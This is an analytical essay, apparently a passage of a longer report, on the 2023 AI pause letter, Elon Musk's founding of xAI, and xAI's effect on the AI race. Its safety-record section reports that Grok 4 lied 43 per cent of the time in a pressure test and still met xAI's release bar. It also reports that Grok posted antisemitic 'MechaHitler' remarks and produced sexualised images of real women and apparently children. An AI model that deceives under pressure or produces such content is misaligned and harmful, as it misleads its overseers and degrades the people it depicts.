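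Developers could have avoided guessing the right date by agreeing in advance on what would make them stop. Anthropic did something like this in 2023, when it promised to pause if its safety procedures fell behind. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes that promise in a letter to AI companies. So in a year that Amodei considers too early for a pause, his company thought one might make sense given the right trigger. Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of the promise in February 2026, about six months before the incidents that convinced Amodei to slow down.

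In November 2026 Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress, not one or two, to make the risk very small. If he is right, half a year of research on the weak models of 2023 would have contributed little, and the shared rules the letter requested would have been more valuable.

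## Why did Elon Musk sign the pause letter and found xAI in the same month?

Musk probably signed the letter and founded xAI because, as he said that July, he would have liked a pause but did not expect one, and wanted to build AI his own way instead. But he also stood to gain if OpenAI stopped work, and he signed the letter without mentioning his new company. Company filings, court papers and news reports establish the order of events. His motives are less certain, partly because the most damaging account comes from OpenAI, which he was suing.

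### Musk's first AI laboratory

Musk had already helped start one AI laboratory, OpenAI, because he was afraid of who else might build the technology. In a May 2015 email later disclosed in court, Altman told him that nobody could realistically stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Two months later they had dinner with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who would become co-founders. According to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk, the main question that evening was whether a new laboratory could catch up with Google's DeepMind and stay competitive.

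Musk and Altman apparently also planned a public call for restraint. TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) describes a 2015 exchange in which Altman mentioned a "regulation letter", which seems to have been an appeal for AI regulation from the new laboratory. Altman was happy to leave Musk's name off it publicly, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." So eight years before March 2023, Musk had already agreed to combine a new laboratory with a public warning.

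OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk as co-chair of its board. He promised $1 billion. OpenAI says he claims to have given about $40 million.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise much more money, but they disagreed about who would control it. OpenAI says Musk insisted on being chief executive, with most of the shares and a majority of the board. Sutskever replied in an email that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that this structure would let Musk become the dictator if he chose to.

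According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told a jury that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman also testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children.

Musk also proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. He resigned from the board in February 2018. Around that time he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to its competitors was "0%", adding "Not 1%." He still saw Google as the company to beat, but when he founded xAI five years later, he had to catch up with OpenAI.

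### From the filing to the announcement

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | News reports say Musk is recruiting for a rival to ChatGPT |
| 9 March | Musk registers X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | News reports name Musk as a signatory |
| 14 April | The Nevada filing comes to light |
| 16 June | Musk says he never expected anyone to agree to a pause |
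| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |

The filing lists Musk as the only director and Jared Birchall as secretary, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. OpenAI's counterclaims identify Birchall as Musk's personal wealth manager. In September 2017, during the quarrel over control of OpenAI, Birchall had also registered a company for Musk called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

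Musk had begun to collect what an AI developer needs. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023), an AFP report, cites an Insider story that he had bought thousands of powerful processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter. By 12 July, xAI's website listed a team of 12 men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind (Fortune, 2023).

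Musk registered xAI 13 days before the date on the pause letter, and 20 days before *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (Capelouto, 2023) reported his signature. He announced the company almost four months after the letter. People often say that he called for a pause and then founded xAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, TechYes' live report from the 2026 trial, puts the letter shortly before the incorporation. AFP gives the right dates, but its opening lines still describe the founding as coming "despite recently calling for an overall pause".

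Musk registered xAI before any laboratory had a chance to answer the letter, so he can't have been responding to its failure. This contradicts the kinder explanation that the usual account suggests, in which he asked for a pause, saw that nobody would stop, and reluctantly started building.

The dates also cast doubt on OpenAI's account. Musk registered X.AI five days before GPT-4 came out, but OpenAI's counterclaims describe the acclaim for GPT-4 in March 2023 and say he set out to build a competitor because he "could not tolerate" such success at a company he had abandoned. ChatGPT's success the previous winter is a more likely trigger.

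OpenAI also calls the incorporation "clandestine", which is only partly fair. Musk didn't announce it, and the filing went unnoticed for five weeks. But Fortune (2023) reported on his plans for a ChatGPT rival on 28 February, and had asked for comment from Igor Babuschkin, a researcher who later joined xAI. Anyone at OpenAI who read the technology news that week could have known roughly what Musk was planning, though not that he had formed a company.

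At least one member of OpenAI's board, Shivon Zilis, knew that Musk was starting a competitor. Zilis, who has four children with Musk, had long carried messages between him and OpenAI's founders. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes a text in which she told a friend that Musk was starting "a competitive effort" and "will recruit out of OpenAI", so she would have to leave the board. She left in 2023.

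### The public benefit company

Musk registered xAI as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a legal duty to the public. The Decoder reports that xAI's stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess this impact every year and to publish a report.

xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. Few people noticed until CNBC reported the change in August 2025, a report MediaPost relayed in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. OpenAI's lawyers were still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in April 2025, and xAI's own lawyers made the same mistake a month later.

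xAI's decision to drop its formal promise to the public is weak evidence about Musk's motives in March 2023. The timing looks bad for him, because xAI dropped the promise within ten weeks of 29 February 2024, when he first sued OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its own founding promises to the public. But xAI's promise was vague and carried only a light duty to report, so Musk gave up little by making it or dropping it. He could also have meant well in 2023 and changed his mind once he was raising billions of dollars.

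### What Musk said that year

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that AI could destroy civilisation, and that the probability, however small, was "non-trivial". In the same interview he promised to build "TruthGPT", a truth-seeking AI, as a third option besides OpenAI and Google, and admitted that he was starting late.

Speaking about the letter at a technology conference in France on 16 June, Musk said he had not expected agreement but wanted to state "for the record" that "I think we should pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). He also repeated his call for strong regulation.

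Musk gave his fullest explanation on 12 July, the day he announced xAI, in an online discussion with two members of Congress. He said he would pause AI, or at least digital superintelligence, if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. NBC San Diego describes his position as joining the others because he couldn't beat them. He said he would "grow an AI in a good way", by which he meant making it as curious as possible.

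Musk thought a curious AI would be safe because it would find humans interesting and so want to keep them around. This is a hope about how such a system would behave, and it gives engineers no method for building one. Interest also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since biologists are interested in mice and still kill them in experiments. But the idea shows that Musk thought he had an approach to safety that his rivals lacked, and a founder who believes that has a reason to build AI even if he fears it.

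Two days later he was more combative, saying in an audio discussion that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). The Tribune reports that he wanted to offer a "good AGI" as an alternative to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, after accusing companies like OpenAI and Google of ignoring the risks to humans.

Musk gave his biographer a more personal account. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract published in September 2023, presents him as on a mission to make AI less dangerous. According to Gizmodo's summary of their interview, Musk had been thinking about machines that could make people obsolete, perhaps sooner than anyone expected, and realised he "can't just sit around and do nothing."

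### Did he sign to hold OpenAI back?

OpenAI argues in its counterclaims that the moratorium would have stalled it while everyone else caught up, "most notably Musk". OpenAI is making this argument in a lawsuit, but the claim that it would have been stalled follows from the letter itself. The letter's limit was GPT-4, which OpenAI already had, so OpenAI would have had to stop there. A new company with no model could have obeyed the letter and kept working at full speed for six months.

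If OpenAI were 18 months ahead of a newcomer and paused for six months while the newcomer kept working, its lead would shrink to 12 months. The newcomer would benefit even if the pause did nothing for safety.

Musk's silence about his company is the best evidence that he had this in mind. At the trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he hadn't disclosed xAI when he signed. According to TechYes, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of signatories, which doesn't explain why he kept the company quiet. Readers took his signature as the opinion of a worried outsider, and they would have judged it differently if they had known he was building a competitor.

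OpenAI also points to what Musk did after the letter. It says that a few weeks later his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI without mentioning xAI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued in March 2024 that Musk had sued so that xAI could catch up. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit, a bid that OpenAI calls a sham.

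By then Musk clearly wanted to hinder OpenAI. But the quarrel had grown much larger since the letter, so his conduct in 2025 is weak evidence of what he wanted in March 2023. He could also have had better reasons for suing than competition, since he had donated to a non-profit that now had a very large commercial business.

The letter's origin and signatories count against the idea that it was a trick. The Future of Life Institute wrote it, not Musk, and although AFP calls the institute "Musk-funded", it had recruited Bengio, Russell and thousands of others as signatories who had nothing to gain from xAI. At most, Musk took advantage of a letter that others meant sincerely.

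The letter would also have been a poor trick for delaying xAI's competitors. A six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, and xAI did not begin rolling out its chatbot, Grok, until November. OpenAI said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 yet, so it might have lost little by pausing, although Musk may not have known this when he signed. He said in June that he never thought anyone would stop, and if that is true, he can't have been counting on the delay.

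Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt made a broader version of the accusation in court, suggesting that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. When Musk said a meeting with President Obama had been about AI safety, Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said so.

Musk demanded control of OpenAI in 2017, left after he failed to get it, and warned about the company again once it was ahead. But someone who sincerely distrusted everyone else with AI would have done the same things, so we can't tell from his actions whether he wanted safety or power, and he may not have seen much difference between them.

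The trial did not settle this. It concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to let the lawyers make it about AI safety. When Musk's lawyer insisted that the risk of extinction was real, she replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", according to Piedmont Exedra. The jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports, so it did not have to decide what he had wanted in 2023.

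### A hedge, or a statement for the record?

Musk could also have sincerely wanted a pause and started xAI in case it didn't happen. His long record of warnings supports this. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (Pastis, 2023) takes its title from a remark Musk made in 2014, when he had little commercial interest in AI and no laboratory to protect. He made that remark nine years before the pause letter, so he probably didn't invent his fear of AI to slow down a competitor.

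Musk's July 2023 statement that he would press pause if he could is also consistent with hedging. But someone who is hedging usually has some hope of getting the outcome he prefers, and Musk said he had none. According to Bizz Buzz, he said in a deposition that became public in 2026 that he had signed the letter because "it seemed like a good idea". That sounds as if he signed because he agreed with the letter rather than as part of a plan.

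Musk may have thought a pause was hopeless but still worth asking for, as many people do when they sign petitions. This explanation is weak because it relies on what he said afterwards. By June the press had found the Nevada filing and no laboratory had paused, so he had good reason to present the letter as a gesture that nobody, including him, had expected to work.

The explanations differ most over what Musk would have done if OpenAI and Google had agreed to stop. If he was trying to hold OpenAI back, he would have kept building. If he was hedging, he would have stopped too. If he was only making a statement, he probably never thought much about what he would do. No laboratory agreed to stop, so these predictions were never tested.

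In March 2023 Musk could have announced xAI and promised that it would stop at the same level of capability as everyone else, which would have required almost no sacrifice from a two-week-old company. The letter was addressed to all laboratories, so in principle it covered his own, but he signed it as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Leaving out xAI is hard to reconcile with a careful plan to get a pause and hedge against its failure.

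Musk had another motive, which had little to do with extinction. In February 2023 he was complaining that ChatGPT was too restricted. When a user posted that it had refused to use a racial slur even in a hypothetical emergency, he called this "concerning". In Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’*, a policy watcher in Washington suggests that his fight against "woke" AI was a significant factor in his call for a pause. That is one observer's guess about the letter, but that fight better explains why he founded xAI, since he was recruiting researchers to build a chatbot without those restrictions, according to press reports from February.

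On balance, Musk's own July explanation is the most convincing, but he left out that he disliked the way OpenAI was building AI for reasons besides safety, and that a pause would have suited his new company. These could both be true even if he was sincere about the danger.

### What the episode proves about pauses

A pause might seem impossible if even a signatory of the letter was building a competitor. Leading figures in AI had already reached that conclusion without mentioning xAI. Mollman quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, who thought the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America. Pichai called it "a collective action problem". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times that a pause was "not plausibly implementable".

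Musk's behaviour adds less to their case than it seems to. The letter proposed a pause that would include all the key actors, and no such agreement existed when he founded xAI. Founding xAI shows what one developer does when he expects everyone else to continue.

With the stag hunt payoffs described earlier, being careful is the better choice only if the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of being careful too. If Musk had put that chance at 10 per cent, his expected payoff would have been 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 from being careful and 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1 from rushing. He would have rushed even though he would have preferred everyone to hold back. He would also have rushed in a prisoner's dilemma, so his decision to build doesn't show which game the developers are playing. The difference matters for a pause, because developers who all trusted each other to pause would still race in a prisoner's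 dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

The episode exposes two gaps in the letter's design. First, a limit set at the level of the best existing model restrains the leader but not newcomers, so any lasting pause has to include a rule for companies still catching up. Second, nobody was checking who the newcomers were. The Nevada filing was a public record that Musk's co-signatories could have looked up, but it took 36 days to come to light. The chips were about as visible as the filing, since Insider had learned of thousands of processors by mid-April. This fits Tegmark's argument that outsiders can detect large AI projects by their hardware.

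Fortune (2026) reports that when Musk's lawsuit came to trial, OpenAI still described it as an attempt to undercut its growth for xAI's benefit. Even if this is true, it discredits only one of the pause letter's more than 30,000 signatories, and doesn't show that people who call for a pause are generally insincere. Most of the others had no AI company, and those who worked at DeepMind were asking their own employer to stop.

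The letter's argument that AI is too dangerous to build quickly could be right even if Musk signed it insincerely. Sincerity matters more when developers negotiate, because each has to rely on the others' promises. OpenAI says in a court filing that a rival once used a call for safety as a weapon. If its managers believe that, they will be wary of the next rival who suggests slowing down, even a sincere one.

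### Laboratories founded to keep AI out of the wrong hands

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded by people who thought AI was dangerous and that those already building it would not handle it well. Musk and Altman agree that AI could wipe out humanity, and Fortune (2023) presents this shared belief as the reason they are racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests.

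Musk testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI so that companies like Google would not have sole control of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. To counterbalance Google, OpenAI had to be nearly as good at AI. Its charter, as quoted in the counterclaims, says that to be effective "OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities."

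Staying at the frontier of AI was expensive. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 took nearly 1.2 million times as much compute to train as GPT-1 had five years earlier. Donations couldn't pay for that growth, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could give investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. OpenAI, which Altman had proposed as an alternative to one large technology company, now depended on another. By September 2020, Musk was complaining on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially "captured" it.

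Anthropic's founders were worried about OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led research until he left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. He has said they believed that models would keep getting more capable as they got bigger, and that someone had to work on safety from the start instead of adding it later.

For a while Anthropic tried to work at the frontier of AI without advancing it. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a similar product, that November. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, about a year after training it, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

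Musk's worry in 2023 was about OpenAI, Microsoft and Google together. When he was asked in cross-examination at the trial why he had never formed a non-profit to pursue AGI if he cared about it so much, he answered, "I did. I created OpenAI", according to Piedmont Exedra. "Why would I create another one?" But he also conceded to Savitt that xAI is a for-profit company, and that the risk to safety he sees in such companies applies to his own.

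The 2013 model helps to separate two worries that founders tend to confuse. A founder may fear that the leader is careless, or that the leader will succeed and then misuse its AI. Only the fear of misuse counts as enmity in the model. A latecomer that is d behind and has no enmity undercuts a leader with safety level s only when s − d > s, which is never true. A latecomer that worries only about accidents therefore has no reason to overtake, because it would have to be even more careless than the leader.

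If the latecomer thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, its enmity is 1 and the condition becomes s − d > 0, so it should race whenever it has any chance of winning. In this model, then, fear of AI in the wrong hands leads developers to join the race, while fear of accidents doesn't.

This logic need not apply to real founders who know how to make AI safer without losing speed, or who have enough money to close the gap. Founders may also hope to influence the leader without overtaking it, as Anthropic says it does. These are sensible reasons for a safety-minded group to start a company, but they don't apply equally well to everyone who gives them. Anthropic's founders had run large parts of the research they wanted to make safer. Musk had money and chips, but his approach to safety relied on a theory about curiosity.

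Fear alone can't explain why new AI developers appear. Many thousands of frightened people signed the letter, but very few founded AI companies, because doing so takes a fortune and a team of specialists. Google, Meta and others were building AI for ordinary commercial reasons, so a race would still have started sooner or later without Musk's fear of Google in 2015, though perhaps with fewer companies.

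Still, the founders of OpenAI had feared that Google would build powerful AI without enough care, and they brought some of that about. Google had kept its own chatbot from the general public, but it announced Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The founders succeeded if their main aim was to stop one company from controlling AI, but if they mainly wanted to make Google more careful, they made it less careful, at least that winter.

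OpenAI's founders had seen the danger of a crowded race. Their 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares their values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify. Musk had told his co-founders that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and they turned him down because they didn't trust him with the resulting AI.

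## What did xAI's entry do to the race?

xAI reached the frontier about two years after Musk founded it, but it has had trouble staying there. By most outside measures it has also been less careful than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There is little evidence that it lowered their standards, or that they released models sooner because of Grok. The clearest way it has sped up a rival is by renting Anthropic a very large number of chips.

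### Two years to the frontier

xAI launched its chatbot Grok on 4 November 2023, eight months after Musk registered the company. *Timeline of xAI*, a wiki chronology, quotes the company's description of it as "the best we could do with 2 months of training". By xAI's own figures, the model behind it correctly answered 73 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86 per cent that March. Grok-2 narrowly beat GPT-4's score in August 2024, so xAI took about 17 months to match a model that OpenAI had released five days after xAI's incorporation.

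By then GPT-4 was no longer the best model. xAI first overtook the leaders in February 2025, when an early version of Grok 3 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That July, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that Grok 4 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines the results of many tests.

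| Model | Date | Compared with the best models of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 73% on MMLU, against 86% for GPT-4 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Joint second in Chatbot Arena |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | First in Chatbot Arena |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | First on the Artificial Analysis index, with 73 against 70 |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 17th on the index in May |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 61 on the index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 |
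| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | Outside the top six on the index in late October |

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces easy tests with harder ones, so index scores cannot be compared across rows. xAI never led for long. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 after four weeks.

The company bought much of this progress. It had raised only $134.7 million from outside investors by December 2023, but it raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. It first planned to train its models on a supercomputer built with Oracle, but within two months it dropped that plan and built its own data centre, Colossus, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee.

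According to *Timeline of xAI*, the company built Colossus in 122 days and brought it online in September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said such a project would normally take about four years. Nvidia sold xAI the chips, so he was not a neutral judge, but nobody disputes that the construction was unusually fast.

Some of the steps that let xAI build so fast harmed the neighbours. Local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, so the project surprised much of the city. xAI ran gas turbines until it could get enough power from the grid, and environmental groups say it did so without the necessary permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center later said xAI was probably the largest industrial source of smog-forming pollution in Memphis.

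xAI began work on a second site, Colossus 2, in March 2025. Epoch AI estimated its power at 946 megawatts in September 2026, which made it the largest AI data centre in operation. Planners had expected the first Colossus to need 150 megawatts at its peak.

### Falling behind again

xAI fell behind despite having so many chips. By mid-February 2026, half of the 12 men on its founding team had left, including Igor Babuschkin, who went to start a firm that invests in AI safety. SpaceX had bought xAI earlier that month at a valuation of $250 billion.

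On 12 March another co-founder, Guodong Zhang, announced that he had left. In a post the same day, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", so he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up".

xAI's low point came in May, when Grok 4.3 ranked 17th on the Artificial Analysis index (刘, 2026, *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗*). By 12 August, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best model. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put it 23 points above Grok 4.3 and behind only Anthropic's two best models. Grok 4.6 also cost less than half as much as Claude Opus 5 for the same amount of text.

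Some people in the industry credit SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular AI programming tool. SpaceX announced the $60 billion all-share deal in June. Cursor has said that Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens (pieces of text) recording how programmers edited code and worked with AI agents. Liu warns against crediting the purchase alone, because compute, training methods and engineering also mattered.

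The recovery did not last. In June, Musk had promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out five or six weeks apart, but Grok 4.8 was still in testing 11 weeks after Grok 4.7.

Nine days after Grok 4.7 appeared, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Google as back among the top three laboratories. The other two were OpenAI and Anthropic, so xAI was outside the top three. On 27 October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis' ranking (2026), and a Google model was sixth. The leader scored 58 and the sixth-placed model 50, so Grok was at least eight points behind the leader. In November, the top three models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Artificial Analysis'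 *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Grok 4.7 was still good at some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Grok 4.7 beat Google's new model on a test of long office tasks. But Musk admits that xAI is behind. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), he was asked on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He said it could not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He expected Grok 5 to do better in two or three months. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026.

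### The safety record

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from AI. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August.

By then xAI had released Grok 4, on 9 July, without any report on safety tests. Safety researchers Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised this, and Marks called it "reckless". xAI published a model card six weeks after the launch, on the same day as the framework. A model card describes how a developer tested a model and what it found. xAI had also released Grok-2 without a model card.

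The framework is weakest on the risk of losing control of an AI. One of its main measures is a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and xAI requires only that a model lie less than half the time before release. Grok 4 lied 43 per cent of the time, so it passed. The rule is easy for a company to check, but it allows the release of a model that lies too often to be trusted with much.

The day before Grok 4's launch, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that for 16 hours a change to the bot's code and instructions had made it adopt the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

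A worse scandal began in late December 2025, when users of X had Grok edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January, and the following week said it would block edits that undressed real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations.

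Outside ratings from 2025 put xAI well below its main rivals:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | C+ | C | C− | D |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D |

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, has independent experts grade the companies. SaferAI is a non-profit that rates how companies manage risk. Both rely largely on what companies publish, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. Still, xAI's grade from the institute was no better in December, after xAI had published its framework and model card. None of its rivals did well either, and SaferAI gave xAI and Google similar ratings.

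xAI says it has improved since. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes an "entirely new safeguard stack" and reports that the model let through only 3.3 per cent of risky requests in a test of hacking prompts. The company designed that test itself, so the figure is hard to compare with those of other developers.

In the 2013 model, a team that is behind cuts safety because precautions slow it down. xAI fit that pattern when it released Grok 4 before its safety report and when it missed the deadline for the framework. The two scandals fit it badly, because blocking sexualised pictures of real people would hardly have delayed the next Grok. From the start, Musk had wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions. In February 2026, a former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship.

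Some of xAI's worst conduct might have happened even without rivals. It could also have been a way to compete, since a permissive chatbot offers users something other companies refuse them. But that would be competition for customers, which has little to do with who builds the most powerful AI first.

### Would a pause just have handed the lead to xAI?

xAI is the best example for people who think a leader's halt is futile. If someone with enough money can start from nothing and reach the frontier in two years, they argue, a careful leader that stops will soon find a less careful newcomer in its place.

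The dates don't support the claim that the pause requested in the 2023 letter would have given xAI the lead, because that pause would have ended before xAI had released anything. If the leaders had stopped at GPT-4 and xAI had continued at its actual pace, it would have caught up in August 2024. The halt would therefore have had to last almost a year and a half for xAI to take the lead.

If OpenAI had stopped alone, Google or Anthropic would have overtaken it long before xAI did. A newcomer matters more to a pause that lasts for years, which some advocates now want. But two years is enough time for governments to notice a company that needs hundreds of megawatts of power.

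xAI might also have been slower if the others had really stopped. It hired most of its founding team from Google and DeepMind, and by the end of 2024 it had recruited at least nine people from OpenAI. It could copy methods that others had shown to work, and it bought chips that Nvidia had developed for a booming market. Later it trained on Cursor's records of programmers working with AI agents, many of which presumably ran on its rivals' models. An entrant that follows a moving leader gets a lot of help, and after overtaking a leader that has stopped, it has to find its own way.

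Not every rich entrant can do the same. The AI company Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, but nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. Meta has far more money than xAI had at the start, yet Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes both Meta and xAI as "long stuck in AI's second tier" before that August. Musk could draw on the largest private fortune in the world, a social network full of training data, and engineers from his other companies.

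The argument also undermines itself, because the easier it is to catch up, the less a leader loses by stopping for a while. If a newcomer can reach the front in two years, a former leader that still has its researchers, chips and latest model should be able to return much faster. xAI went from 17th place to level with OpenAI in about three months.

That is little comfort to a leading developer that expects recursive self-improvement within months, because it may believe that whoever is ahead then will stay ahead for good. xAI's history doesn't test this belief, because xAI repeatedly fell behind when catching up was still possible.

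### Did xAI lower its rivals' standards?

A careless entrant could lower standards by winning customers with products that other developers consider too risky, or by giving those developers an excuse to relax their own standards. OpenAI's clause on rivals' weak safeguards allows for such an excuse, and xAI is the sort of developer that might trigger it, though OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was using the clause.

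Sexual content is the case that most suggests a rival followed xAI. xAI introduced a flirtatious animated companion, Ani, in July 2025. The next month Altman said in an interview that he was proud OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. In October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI may have been following xAI, but Altman said it was making the change because it now had better tools for protecting vulnerable users and could treat adults like adults. OpenAI later postponed the change.

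The bigger companies' lapses in reporting safety tests came before Grok 4. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI had already set a bad example with Grok-2, but Google and OpenAI had been cutting corners under pressure from each other since ChatGPT, so xAI's example isn't needed to explain their lapses.

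In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. xAI was losing its founders and dropping down the rankings at the time, so Anthropic was more likely worried about competition from OpenAI and Google.

After Grok 4, at least some of the influence ran the other way, from rivals to xAI. Rivals' employees complained about the missing safety report, and xAI then published one. This looks like Amodei's race to the top, but European law probably explains it at least as well. On 31 July 2025, xAI agreed to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. New duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August, and xAI published its documents 18 days later.

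Between July and December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's grades for OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose slightly, while xAI's stayed the same. The two companies' grades might have risen more without a careless competitor, but any such effect was too weak to see in these grades.

### Did Grok make rivals go faster?

The best documented reaction concerns data centres. In September 2024, as Colossus came online, The Information reported that Altman had told Microsoft executives he was worried that xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI still got most of its compute from Microsoft, and wanted more compute sooner. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with several partners to spend $500 billion on data centres.

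OpenAI and Microsoft were already discussing a giant data centre named Stargate in March 2024, before xAI had announced its plans for Memphis. So Altman's fear can't have been the origin of the plan, even though this looks like an arms race in computing. It may have made OpenAI more impatient with Microsoft.

There is also slight evidence that Grok pushed OpenAI to cut prices. When Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 21 September, according to SpaceXAI's comparison, those prices had fallen to $4 and $20. Grok cost $2 and $6. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and companies often cut the price of an older model when they have a better one to sell. Even if Grok did prompt the cut, lower prices don't show that AI progress sped up.

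Axios wrote that August that the gains by SpaceX and Meta were "putting new pressure" on OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a journalist's reasonable judgement about the market, but it is not evidence of what either rival did. DeepSeek and Alibaba released new models on the same day as Grok 4.6. Training a model takes much longer than a day, so the timing was either a coincidence or the result of last-minute changes to launch dates.

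xAI's rivals didn't slow down when Grok fell behind, which they should have done if xAI were driving the pace. Anthropic produced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, when Grok was heading for 17th place. Google followed with four models in seven weeks that autumn, when Grok was out of the top six again. This is a crude test, because a developer may start a training run in response to a rival and finish it long after the rival has faded, but it suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google react mostly to each other.

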